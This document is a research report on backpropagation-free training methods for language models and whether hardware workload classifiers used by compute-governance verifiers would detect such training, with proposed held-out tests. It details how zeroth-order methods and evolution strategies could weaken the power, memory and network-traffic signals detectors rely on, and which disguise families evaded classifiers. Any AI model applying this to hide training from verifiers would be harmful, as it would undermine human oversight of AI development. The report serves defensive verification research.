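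*Align, then memorise* (2020) reports that direct feedback alignment had trained several modern architectures about as well as backpropagation, but was known to fail on convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, replace each random matrix with a small network that learns to predict the right answer from a layer's output, and use the small network's slopes to send the error back. On ImageNet, a convolutional network reached 61.3 per cent accuracy with their method, 44.2 with the original and 69.2 with backpropagation. The corresponding figures for a small Transformer were 66.3, 0.7 and 73.6 per cent.

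In these ImageNet tests, each network was divided into only three modules, and each module was trained internally with ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, an easier image test, the convolutional network scored 85.4 per cent with four modules and 81.5 per cent with sixteen, compared with 92.2 per cent for backpropagation.

The largest language model trained with direct feedback alignment has 1.07 billion weights. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used scattered laser light to do the random multiplications. With the same settings, an electronic version of the method ended at about the same loss as backpropagation, and the optical version learned somewhat more slowly. This is weaker evidence than the model's size suggests, because the training text was only 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and the model's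 context was only 24 tokens long. Also, only 330 million weights received the random signal directly, and the other weights inside each block were trained by local backpropagation. The optical run took about 20 hours, compared with two for backpropagation.

### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the values of the layer above, and the network first adjusts its hidden values, then its weights, to reduce the prediction errors. The quantity it lowers is

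E = ½ × sum over layers of (the layer's value − the value predicted from below)²

During training, the program fixes the output at the right answer, which is 12 in the toy network. The first layer predicts a hidden value of 6, and the second predicts an output equal to the hidden value. The hidden value settles at 9, leaving an error of 3 at each layer. Each weight then changes in proportion to its layer's error times its layer's input, which is 3 × 3 = 9 for a and 3 × 9 = 27 for b. Backpropagation would also raise both weights, but in a slightly different proportion.

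In predictive coding, a large network needs many rounds of adjustment before it settles, so each training step takes more computation. Some implementations skip the settling, and Wu and colleagues point out that the method then becomes ordinary training with local losses.

Qin and Huang note that predictive coding matches backpropagation on shallow networks. In their tests, it reached 40.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.2 per cent for backpropagation, and did no better than guessing on CIFAR-100. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a way to train very deep networks on simple tasks, but says it is still unknown whether standard Transformers can learn by predictive coding at all.

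### A separate loss for each block

The most successful family keeps backpropagation but shortens it. Developers divide the network into blocks and attach a small extra head to each block except the last. Each head tries to predict the next token from its block's output, and the error signal travels back only to the start of that block. If h_k is the output of block k and F_k is the calculation the block performs,

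h_k = F_k(h_(k−1)), with block k's weights changing only to reduce loss_k

Each block treats its input as fixed data. It can update its weights as soon as its own backward pass ends, without waiting for later blocks. After training, developers discard the extra heads, and the blocks run as one ordinary model.

*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models with about 125 million and 400 million weights. The larger model's loss with backpropagation was 2.418. With the best heads, its loss was 0.027 higher for two blocks and 0.062 higher for four, which raises perplexity by about 3 and 6 per cent. The first block learned to predict the next token almost as well as the whole model, and later blocks added little. The first block is not trained to prepare information that only later blocks could use.

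In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let some information flow back by a different route. Each extra head scores tokens using a read-only copy of the final layer's weights from the previous step, so all the blocks share one way of representing tokens. They pretrained models of 340 million, 1.3 billion and 2 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The table shows the largest model's results, with accuracy averaged over six language tests taken without any examples.

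| 2-billion-weight model | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 20.93 | 46.1 |
| Two blocks | 21.57 | 45.8 |
| Four blocks | 22.21 | 45.3 |

These perplexity gaps of 3 and 6 per cent are almost the same as those Moon and colleagues found. Both methods were given the same text, but the extra heads add 11 to 13 per cent more computation with two blocks. Assuming six operations per weight per token, the largest run used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the Scher draft's approval threshold.

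Yin and colleagues found that the gap with backpropagation shrank as models grew, but Wu and colleagues found the opposite with a similar method. Their Transformers trained with local losses had 1.2 times the perplexity of those trained with backpropagation at 7 million weights and 1.5 times at 124 million. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues trained each layer separately, so the number of separately trained parts grew from two to twelve, while Yin and colleagues used only two or four. Moon and colleagues also found that going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap.

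In *Breaking Chains with Trees*, Sushma, Nagarsekar and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this limit by arranging the blocks in a tree, so that eight blocks exchange signals through three levels instead of one long chain. They report results competitive with backpropagation on small image tests and on the Wikipedia text that Qin and Huang used.

Local losses also work for adapting finished models. In *Rethinking Local Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) cut models of 4 to 8 billion weights in half. The upper half learned the new task, while the lower half learned to reconstruct the model's original input from the lower half's output. This made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B less likely to lose existing abilities. After fine-tuning on general instructions, its score on school mathematics fell from 69.7 to 46.6 per cent with ordinary backpropagation but rose to 72.1 per cent with the divided model.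 Moon and colleagues note that this method can't be used for pretraining, because an untrained model's input representations are random and reconstructing them teaches it nothing about language.

Companies could adopt the method for ordinary commercial reasons. If each block runs on its own chip, the chips pass values forward but no error signals back, which halves the traffic between them. When Yin and colleagues slowed the link between two chips to one gigabit per second, training slowed by 1.2 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for backpropagation. The traffic is still far larger than a chatbot's. In Moon and colleagues' 400-million-weight model, training sends 2 kilobytes across each boundary for every token, while the token itself is about two bytes. A link with only enough bandwidth for text, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, would therefore still hinder training.

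### Why "forward-only" does not mean "like inference"

Unlike inference, the rules in this section change the weights or compute each layer's error at every step, and most do both.

| Rule | What the chip must keep | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Forward gradients | The random direction, or the seed that generates it, and the current layer's values and rates of change | Once per step, after testing all the directions |
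| Forward-Forward | The current layer's inputs and outputs | Layer by layer, as each finishes with its good and bad examples |
| Direct feedback alignment | Every layer's input until the output error arrives, and the fixed random weights | All layers at once, after the forward pass |
| Predictive coding | Every layer's values and errors while the network settles | After the network settles |
| Separate losses | The values inside one block and its extra head | Block by block, as each finishes its own backward pass |

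The amount of arithmetic is also closer to training than the name suggests. A forward gradient takes three large multiplications per layer, as many as ordinary training. If a layer multiplies inputs X by weights W, and the random direction for those weights is V, the rate of change of its output is

(rate of change of X) × W + X × V

which takes two extra multiplications of the same size. In Qin and Huang's tests, a step with one random direction took 64 milliseconds, compared with 42 for backpropagation. Forward-Forward skips the multiplication that sends an error to the layer below, but each layer still multiplies its own error by its input, and it does so for both good and bad examples. Training with separate losses does everything that ordinary training does, plus the work of the extra heads.

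Zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies resemble inference much more closely, because they compute no layer errors and can go a long time between weight updates. They have also had more success with large models than most of the rules in this section, but mainly in fine-tuning.

Forward gradients, Forward-Forward and predictive coding remain laboratory results. Direct feedback alignment on language does too, despite the billion-weight demonstration. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper that groups rules of this kind, reports that they rarely match backpropagation. Separate losses are the only alternative here that has come close to backpropagation in pretraining a language model with more than a billion weights, and they still use backward passes and frequent weight updates. The most capable alternative for pretraining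 is therefore also the one most similar to the training in verifiers' existing reference sets.

That could change, because the largest models trained with separate losses have grown quickly. In 2020, researchers were testing the method on a language model with 6 million weights, about 1/300 the size of the one Yin and colleagues trained in 2026.

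## What training without backpropagation would show to a detector

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a workload classifier on training without ordinary backpropagation. Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson and colleagues, and Kimpson alone all worked with standard training and variations on it. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some groups have reported how much memory, time or network traffic the alternative methods use, and the detector studies show which of those quantities the classifiers depend on. Combining the two gives predictions, but a direct test could prove any of them wrong.

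### Energy per token

Zeroth-order training avoids the extra energy of the backward pass, but it still uses more energy per token than inference if the verifier counts only the distinct tokens in the training data. MeZO runs each example twice per step. Chaubard and colleagues' method uses 160 directions with two passes each, so it runs every example 320 times per update, while a chatbot usually processes a prompt once.

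Evolution strategies also resemble inference. In a layer 8,192 numbers wide, a rank-one perturbation adds about 0.03 per cent to the arithmetic of the forward pass. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that in plain inference, an H100 must process about 324 answers at once before arithmetic, rather than memory speed, limits it. The number rises to 352 when every answer has a different perturbation. Arithmetic intensity would therefore be little help in telling the two apart.

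Training with a separate loss for each block still uses extra energy, because every block runs its own backward pass and the added heads require more computation.

### Memory growth

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier tracks how much memory use climbs in the first thirty seconds of a job and how long it takes to level off. Memory use should climb little with MeZO, since Malladi and colleagues measured a twelvefold reduction in memory.

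Sarkar and colleagues say their evolution strategy needs barely more memory than inference, though they give no figure. They fine-tuned Transformers inside vLLM, a program that companies use to serve chatbots, and let vLLM use 90 per cent of each chip's memory. vLLM reserves that memory when it starts, so the memory counter would climb and level off much as it does when vLLM serves a chatbot.

Some evolution strategies do keep extra data in memory. When Sarkar and colleagues combined theirs with the Adam optimizer, they stored Adam's two running averages at two bytes per number. For a model with 7 billion weights, that takes 28 gigabytes that inference doesn't need. Rahman and Tajdari's second forest ignores absolute memory levels, so it would not use this difference. A verifier who knew which model the operator was serving could check for the excess separately, unless the serving program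 had already reserved all of the chip's memory.

Giving each block of a network its own loss should reduce memory growth during training but not eliminate it. If one chip trains four equal blocks in turn, it holds only about a quarter of the layer outputs at a time, but it still has to store gradients and running averages.

### The optimizer-update dip

MeZO changes the weights four times per step. For a model with 8 billion weights, each change reads 16 gigabytes and writes 16 back, so a step moves 128 gigabytes, slightly more than the 112 of an ordinary update. The traffic comes in four separate bursts of about 16 milliseconds each, while an ordinary update has a single burst of 55. The chip also has to generate 8 billion random numbers for each burst, and that arithmetic may keep the current from falling as far as it does in an ordinary update. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule averages over 20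 milliseconds, longer than one of these bursts, so a verifier might need a shorter average.

An evolution strategy with 30 full-size perturbations should produce a much longer dip, because each chip rebuilds all 30, at 32 gigabytes apiece, which takes about half a second. The dip would still be easy to miss because it would come so rarely. Kaya and Hashemi's fastest run made about 523 updates in 29 hours, or one every 200 seconds, so only about one five-second recording in 40 would contain an update.

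With rank-one perturbations, the dip may almost disappear. Sarkar and colleagues combine all the perturbations of a weight matrix in one large multiplication, which keeps the chip busy. Only the short step afterwards that rewrites the weights resembles an ordinary update.

Training with separate losses splits the update into pieces, one per block. In 170 of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the chip did something similar, spreading the optimizer update over time instead of doing it in one burst. Their classifier flagged all 170, even though its examples included only ordinary jobs. The dip should therefore be a useful sign of this kind of training.

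### The rhythm of the run

Kimpson and colleagues' facility detector relies on thousands of chips pausing together to exchange gradients. In zeroth-order training, chips exchange only scores, so the pause nearly vanishes. The power draw of a large cluster training this way may resemble that of ordinary training on a single A100, where the training cycle changed the draw by about 0.4 per cent.

A rhythm that weak might still be detectable at a large site. If chips fluctuate together, the total fluctuation grows in proportion to the number of chips, whereas independent fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. Suppose each chip's power has a synchronised cycle of 0.4 per cent and independent fluctuations of 10 per cent. Across 10,000 chips, the synchronised cycle is still 0.4 per cent of the total power, but the independent fluctuations fall to 0.1 per cent. Nobody has measured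 either quantity for these methods.

Evolution strategies update the model less often. One update every 200 seconds is a frequency of 0.005 cycles a second, one-sixtieth of the lowest frequency that the facility detector searches. The detector would need about five hours of readings to record as many cycles as it now records in five minutes at that lowest frequency. A verifier who watches a site for months could collect that much data, but cooling systems, changing user demand and scheduled jobs also cause slow changes in power. Kimpson and colleagues warn that even permitted batch work, such as evaluating a model on a large set of questions, can repeat in a cycle like that of training.

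When each block has its own loss, copies of the model still have to average their gradients. They can average the gradients for one block while computing another, so the pauses may be shallower, but their frequency should stay within the usual range.

### Traffic between chips

Suppose an operator trains a model with 7 billion weights by scoring about a million perturbed copies for each update. At four bytes per score, the chips exchange about 4 megabytes per update. The model's gradient, at two bytes per weight, takes up 14 gigabytes, more than 3,000 times as much.

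Sarkar and colleagues compress the scores further by testing each direction forwards and backwards and recording only which version did better, or that they tied. Five of these three-way results fit in one byte, because 3⁵ is 243 and a byte has 256 possible values. A million copies then need about 105 kilobytes, whatever the model's size. The example combines two different runs, since their million-copy run trained a model with only a few million weights on one chip. For a 7-billion-weight model, they used 8,192 answers at once, whose scores would take 33 kilobytes without compression.

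Evolution strategies, which exchange scores instead of gradients, weaken the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed. In their worked example, each group of 128 chips may send and receive 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for a busy text service. A 14-gigabyte gradient would take 31 hours to cross that link, but 4 megabytes of scores would take 34 seconds. Scher and Thiergart allowed for better training methods to cut gradient traffic 10,000-fold. They also warned that the limit could stop working if training needed less traffic between groups than inference does. Evolution strategies may already meet that condition, although so far mainly in fine-tuning.

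Some runs generate more traffic than this. In their vLLM experiments, Sarkar and colleagues calculated the new weights in one place and sent them to every other copy of the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, that means sending 14 gigabytes to each copy at every update, which a verifier measuring network traffic could see.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of multi-chip training disguised in ways it had not been trained on, and they credit this partly to the traffic between chips. Existing classifiers lose an important clue if that traffic disappears, so the result may not carry over to evolution strategies. Training each block with its own loss removes the error signals that pass back between blocks, but copies of the model still exchange gradients.

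The table summarises these effects. "Measured" means that someone has run such a method and reported the quantity, though not to study detection. The last column covers only separate losses because the other layer-by-layer rules have not trained capable language models.

| Feature | Zeroth-order methods | Evolution strategies | Separate losses for blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy per token | Removed (predicted) | Removed (predicted) | Kept (predicted) |
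| Memory growth | Mostly removed (measured) | Mostly removed (measured) | Weakened (predicted) |
| Optimizer-update dip | Weakened, in several short bursts (predicted) | Rare, and very weak with rank-one perturbations (predicted) | Kept, in smaller pieces (predicted) |
| Rhythm of about one cycle a second | Weakened (predicted) | Removed, with a much slower rhythm in its place (predicted) | Kept or slightly weakened (predicted) |
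| Gradient traffic between chips | Removed (predicted) | Removed if chips share only scores (measured) | Kept between copies, reduced between blocks (predicted) |

### Traces that should remain

A verifier could also look for activity that these methods can't easily do without.

| Trace | What it would look like | How a verifier could observe it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | Answers stop matching those of the declared model | Re-running sampled requests, or a secure processor that records the chip's memory | Predicted |
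| Many model variants tested on the same data | Busy chips with little text entering or leaving | A network tap compared with a power meter | Predicted |
| Random perturbations | Bursts of random-number generation | A probe on the power cable | Measured as a separate job, predicted within training |
| A synchronised update | All the chips change activity together | A rack or building power meter, or a network tap | Predicted |
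| A large total of computation | High energy use over days or weeks | A building power meter | Measured for one small pretraining run, predicted for large ones |

Changing weights are the strongest of these signs, because all training changes weights and serving a finished model does not. Power readings don't reveal the weights, so the verifier needs another way to check them. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they think this would be hard to arrange. If the operator claims to serve a fixed model but its answers came from thousands of perturbed copies, many of those answers should differ from the re-run ones. The verifier would have to allow for rounding differences between chips and for customers' own LoRA versions of the model. Scher and Thiergart also discuss attaching a secure processor to each chip, which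 could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. In 2024, they estimated that one version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips.

The amount of text crossing the network could reveal repeated testing without exposing anyone's data. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply that 128 chips writing answers with a 405-billion-weight model produce about 8,000 tokens, or 17 kilobytes, a second. Over 200 seconds, a chatbot service would send its users about 3.4 megabytes of text. A training run using an evolution strategy would need to send out only kilobytes of scores in that time, because the program that scores the answers can run inside the group. The verifier could measure this difference even if the traffic were encrypted. But some permitted jobs also keep their output inside, such as writing documents for internal use, so unexpectedly low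 traffic would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of training.

Scoring can also leave a trace outside the GPU, because an ordinary program often checks the answers on the host computer's main processor. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the machine used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary jobs and 180 to 230 watts in runs that kept its main processor busy. The GPU's readings included none of this extra power.

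Random-number generation could mislead the classifier, because Gargiulo and Kulp recorded it as one of their non-AI jobs. If a training run spent enough of a recording rebuilding its perturbations, the classifier might label the run as non-AI work. The dip rule would not correct the mistake, because it reconsiders only recordings that the forests have labelled as inference. Random-number generation also leaves a faint trace when perturbations have rank one, because perturbing a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights then takes 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million.

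The synchronised update should become easier to see as a run grows, at least when every answer has its own rank-one perturbation. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and so does adding one perturbation to the update. If each of G chips holds a whole model and each answer is T tokens long, then

(work to rebuild the update) / (work to generate the answers) = G / T

on every chip. With 128 chips and answers of 1,000 tokens, the update adds 13 per cent. With 1,000 chips, the update takes as much arithmetic as writing all the answers. The chips could instead divide the rebuilding among themselves, but they would then have to send one another the results, which are as large as the weights. A big run of this kind would therefore need either a long synchronised calculation or heavy traffic. The calculation consists of large multiplications, which use more power than writing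 text does, so a power meter would probably show a rise and not a dip.

Total computation is the least specific sign of this kind of training. Sarkar and colleagues' largest pretraining run used 180 times as much computation as backpropagation, so pretraining a large model this way would probably take a very large amount of electricity. Fine-tuning takes far less, and its energy use would be hard to distinguish from that of running a popular chatbot.

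### An experiment that would settle it

Most of these predictions could be tested on one instrumented chip. A group could train a model with about 8 billion weights using backpropagation, MeZO, a plain evolution strategy, rank-one perturbations and separate losses. It would record the current and the chip's counters throughout, and check that each run improved the model on new questions. Much of the comparison material already exists. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their data, which they recorded on a hosted H200 that already has a probe attached, and Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads.

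The permitted jobs need as much care as the training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no text generation, and Rahman and Tajdari say their data lacks chatbots serving many users at once. An evolution strategy running inside vLLM does almost exactly that kind of work. The group would need to record the same model in vLLM answering many users, running large evaluations and serving many LoRA versions at once. Without these jobs, a classifier that only detects text generation could appear to recognise evolution strategies.

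The group should also repeat each training run but have the program discard the update after calculating it. The model would learn nothing, but the chip would do nearly the same work. If the classifier flagged both versions equally often, it would be responding to the pattern of computation, not the change in the weights. That could still be useful, but the verifier would need memory snapshots or re-run answers to confirm that training took place.

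Each label needs to describe a whole run rather than a five-second window. If only windows containing a complete update counted as training, a classifier could miss a run that updates every 200 seconds and still score well.

The group would test the published classifiers twice, first unchanged and then with some of the new recordings added to their reference sets. The unchanged classifiers will probably label MeZO as inference when it trains on fixed texts, because Gargiulo and Kulp's 170 inference recordings capture the same kind of forward pass. The outcome for evolution strategies is harder to predict. If the classifiers fail at first but succeed with the new recordings, the existing sensors are good enough and verifiers mainly need broader reference sets. If they fail both times, verifiers would need other measurements, such as network traffic or the contents of memory.

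Testing the predictions about rhythm and traffic takes more than one chip. A server with eight chips, like the ones Rahman and Tajdari used, would be enough to measure the traffic. Measuring the rhythm of a whole building would need a power meter at a working data centre, which Kimpson and colleagues did not have even for ordinary training.

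## Testing a detector on workloads left out of its reference set

Because a verifier can't record a training algorithm it has never heard of, it can test its classifier on a known kind of job instead. It removes every recording of that kind from the reference set, builds the classifier from the rest, and checks how the classifier labels the removed recordings. This held-out test is the closest thing to direct evidence of how a classifier handles unfamiliar work.

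The test result depends on which recordings the verifier leaves out of the reference set. Suppose the verifier has ten recordings of each of 40 jobs and leaves out one recording in ten at random. The classifier has then seen about nine near-copies of every recording in the test, so a high score shows only that it recognises repeats. Leaving out all ten recordings of one job makes the test harder, and leaving out a whole group of related jobs makes it harder still.

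### What developers have left out so far

| Left out of the reference set | Study | Result on the part left out |
|---|---|---|
| One chip model out of nine | Rahman and Tajdari | Above 99% accuracy |
| One undisguised workload | Rahman and Tajdari | 97.6% accuracy on average |
| One group of AI models out of five | Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy |
| One disguise family out of 20 | Rahman and Tajdari | 92.2% detection on average, 42.6% at worst |
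| One disguise out of four | Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% detection for three, 48–88% for the fourth |
| One training algorithm | Nobody | None |

The detector scores well when only the chip or the AI model is missing from its reference set, and a verifier can add either one by recording more jobs. A new disguise may be known only to the operator, as may an unpublished training algorithm, so the tests with new disguises are the closest available comparison for training that uses such an algorithm.

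Rahman and Tajdari sorted their disguised runs into 20 families. For each family, they built the classifier from ordinary jobs and the other 19 families, then measured how much of the left-out family's training it detected. It detected 100 per cent in nine families and between 93 and 100 per cent in six more. In the other five, it detected 87.4, 87.3, 80.4, 59.1 and 42.6 per cent.

The average was 95.2 per cent for the 18 families that they designed without looking inside the classifier. The other two, which exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked, averaged 65 per cent, and including them brings the overall average down to 92.2. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2 per cent for this test, but that figure is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection of runs.)

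An operator trying to hide training would use the disguise that worked best, if it could find out which one that was. The relevant figure for the verifier would then be 42.6 per cent, not the average.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested unfamiliar AI models and unfamiliar disguises separately. For their hardest disguise, detection was 86–100 per cent when the classifier's training data included the disguise but not the AI model, and 48–88 per cent when it included the AI model but not the disguise. Detection was 30–74 per cent when the training data included no disguised examples. These ranges are 95 per cent intervals for the average across the seventeen models, so the rate for any one model could lie outside them. Neither test left out both the disguise and the model, though an operator using an unfamiliar algorithm might well be training an unfamiliar model too.

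### Leaving out the recordings but not the knowledge

Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for spotting the optimizer-update dip raised detection of the hardest disguise from 48–88 per cent to 98–100 per cent, even with no recordings of that disguise in the reference set. However, they wrote the rule after seeing the classifier fail on this disguise. The higher figure is good evidence that the rule catches this disguise, but little evidence of how the detector would handle one its designers hadn't seen.

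Rahman and Tajdari's test has the same weakness. They worked in five rounds, inventing new disguises in each and then improving the classifier. Some improvements were new measurements, such as how memory use levels off, which they added because a particular disguise had evaded an earlier version. When they later held out a family, they removed its recordings but kept any measurements they had added because of it.

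As a stricter comparison, they also tested the previous round's classifier on each round's new disguises before improving it. The table compares those detection rates with the rates after they rebuilt the classifier, again with the tested family held out.

| Round | Previous round's classifier (%) | Rebuilt classifier, family held out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20–95 | 80–100 |
| 3 | 48–57 | 87–100 |
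| 4, one chip | 83–100 | 98–100 |
| 4, several chips | 71–100 | 99.6–100 |
| 5, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100 | 43–87 |

The middle column is closer to what a verifier would face when a new method first appeared, because it would have only the old classifier. The rebuilt classifier drew on similar disguises from the same round and sometimes on new measurements. But Rahman and Tajdari designed each round's disguises to exploit weaknesses in the existing classifier. The middle column may therefore be too pessimistic for someone who adopts an evolution strategy for ordinary commercial reasons and isn't trying to exploit those weaknesses.

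### What five weak families out of 20 can predict

A family counts as weak if the classifier detects less than 90 per cent of it. Five of Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families (25 per cent) were weak. How likely is the next family to be weak?

If each new family has the same chance p of being weak, independently of the others, the probability of finding exactly k weak families among 20 is

C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

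where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k families from 20. The exact binomial interval contains the values of p that fit the result reasonably well. At its lower end, 8.7 per cent, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding five or more weak families. At its upper end, 49.1 per cent, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding five or fewer. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about one weak family in 12 to about one in two.

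The 90 per cent cutoff is arbitrary. Only two families would count as weak with a cutoff of 80 per cent, and six would with 95 per cent.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the next family comes from the same source as the first 20. Several of the 20 share an underlying idea, so when Rahman and Tajdari removed one family, they often left close relatives in the reference set. They group their techniques into six kinds, and three include a weak family. If we count kinds instead of families, the interval for p runs from 12 to 88 per cent. One team also wrote all 20 in the same programming framework, and it warns that real evaders might try a much wider range of tactics.

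All 20 families used backpropagation. A verifier might learn something from the interval about another disguise for backpropagation, but nothing about an evolution strategy, which comes from a different population.

More experiments would help, but only up to a point. Suppose a group held out three classes of training algorithm in turn, and the classifier detected all three. A classifier that failed on 63 per cent of all algorithm classes would still pass three such tests about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, the group would need to test 29 classes without a failure. Researchers probably don't have 29 classes that differ from one another as much as MeZO differs from backpropagation. Held-out tests are therefore much better at exposing a bad detector than at proving that a good one will detect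 unfamiliar algorithms.

### New attacks on old networks

Computer security researchers have faced this problem for decades. Intrusion detection systems monitor computers and networks for signs of an attack, and attackers keep inventing new methods.

In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US defence research agency. It built an isolated network that imitated an Air Force base, with simulated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail and browsing the web. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, reports that six research groups received seven weeks of data with labelled attacks, then two weeks of unlabelled data that included new kinds of attack. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63 to 93 per cent of the old attacks, depending on the category. In the two categories where they did worst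 on new attacks, they missed roughly half.

How well the systems detected new attacks depended on how closely those attacks resembled old ones. The new programs for scanning a network resembled the scanners in the labelled data, and two systems detected almost 90 per cent of all scans with very few false alarms. Attacks that gave an outsider access to a machine varied much more, and no system detected more than 35 per cent of them.

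The laboratory designed the 1999 test mainly to measure how well systems detected new attacks, and developers had a year's warning that this was the weak point. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that the best systems in each category detected 72 per cent of the old attacks on average but only 19 per cent of the new ones. For ten of the 58 attack types, no system detected a single attack. The scoring was also lenient, because it ignored attacks that a system's developers hadn't designed it to catch.

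They also describe how to predict some failures without running a test. The analyst needs to know where an attack leaves evidence and which data and features the detector uses. If the evidence isn't in the data, or the detector doesn't extract the relevant feature, it will miss the attack. Otherwise, it may or may not catch it. By the same reasoning, a detector that relies on gradient traffic alone should miss an evolution strategy that exchanges only scores. A verifier can do this analysis for each new algorithm and use its limited laboratory time for the cases the analysis doesn't settle.

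Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that machine learning is better at recognising activity like its examples than at finding something new. They thought this partly explained why researchers had published many learned intrusion detectors but organisations had deployed few. In *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022), Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues are more hopeful about programs that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, because these don't need examples of attacks. Testing such a program requires leaving some kinds of permitted job out of the reference set, as well as training, since a new kind of permitted job may also look abnormal.

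### Malware from the future

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors had reached 0.99 when *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two of them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

One study tested two malware detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. When the apps were split at random into examples for building the detectors and apps for testing them, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When the detectors were built from the 2014 apps and tested on those from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split nearly always puts some members of a family in the examples and others in the test. In real use, new families appear after the developers have built the detector.

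*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps from five years. It found that correcting these errors could cut a well-known detector's performance by up to half, and that developers need to retrain and retune detectors regularly.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. Every example in the reference set must be older than every item in the test. The harmless and malicious items must come from the same period. The test must also contain a realistic proportion of malicious items.

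The second condition is easy to overlook. When the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, the two detectors scored 0.77 and 0.65 instead of 0.58 and 0.32. The scores rose because a detector can partly learn to tell old apps from new ones. A verifier could make the same mistake by recording chatbots in spring and evolution strategies in autumn. If the laboratory updated its chip software in between, the detector might learn to recognise the update instead of the workload.

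The third condition affects how much a verifier can trust an alarm. Training made up more than 60 per cent of Rahman and Tajdari's runs, and about 97 per cent of the windows that their classifier flagged were training. At a site that mostly does permitted work, a much smaller share of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. If 100 out of 10,000 windows came from training, the classifier would flag 99 of them, but also about 303 of the 9,900 permitted windows, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 windows came from training, about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

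### Websites that nobody is monitoring

Tor is a network that hides which websites people visit. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper tries to work out the site from the pattern of encrypted traffic. For years, researchers mostly tested this in a closed world, where users visit only the sites the eavesdropper is monitoring. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) explains that the open world is harder because visits to unmonitored sites vastly outnumber the visits the eavesdropper wants to find, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

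Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, evaluated the attack on real Tor traffic. Accuracy was above 95 per cent when an eavesdropper monitored five popular sites, but below 80 per cent for 25 sites. They concluded that monitoring more than a small set of sites was probably infeasible in practice.

That conclusion may have been too strong. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) finds that the best current attacks still work under realistic conditions. According to a summary on the Tor Project's forum, *Paper on success of website fingerprinting attacks against Tor*, when 9 per cent of visits were to monitored sites, the attack detected about 92 per cent of them, and about 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. This implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent of visits were to monitored sites, about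 two-thirds of the alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A detector can therefore do well in an open-world test, but the result applies to a particular mix of traffic.

The two sides of the test also need different kinds of data. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) compared genuine Tor traffic with 28 earlier datasets and found that the artificial ones were a poor basis for conclusions about real users. The 2026 study still uses artificial visits for the monitored sites, arguing that this protects people's privacy and that genuine traffic doesn't come with reliable page labels.

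A verifier could divide the work in the same way. It can run the training jobs itself, because it must be certain that they are training. It should record the permitted jobs in working data centres, because a laboratory is unlikely to think of everything customers run. Rahman and Tajdari name data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics among the common jobs their collection lacks. Operators would have to agree to the recordings, and the verifier would need a way to confirm that none of the jobs was training.

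### A stronger protocol

A better test would leave out whole classes of algorithm instead of single methods. Recordings of MeZO may help a classifier recognise evolution strategies, which work similarly. The verifier could first leave out evolution strategies alone, then every zeroth-order method. A much worse second result would mean that the first depended on similar methods in the reference set. The verifier should also run separate tests for training with a separate loss for each block and training with forward gradients. Each test should also leave out the AI model that the missing algorithm trains.

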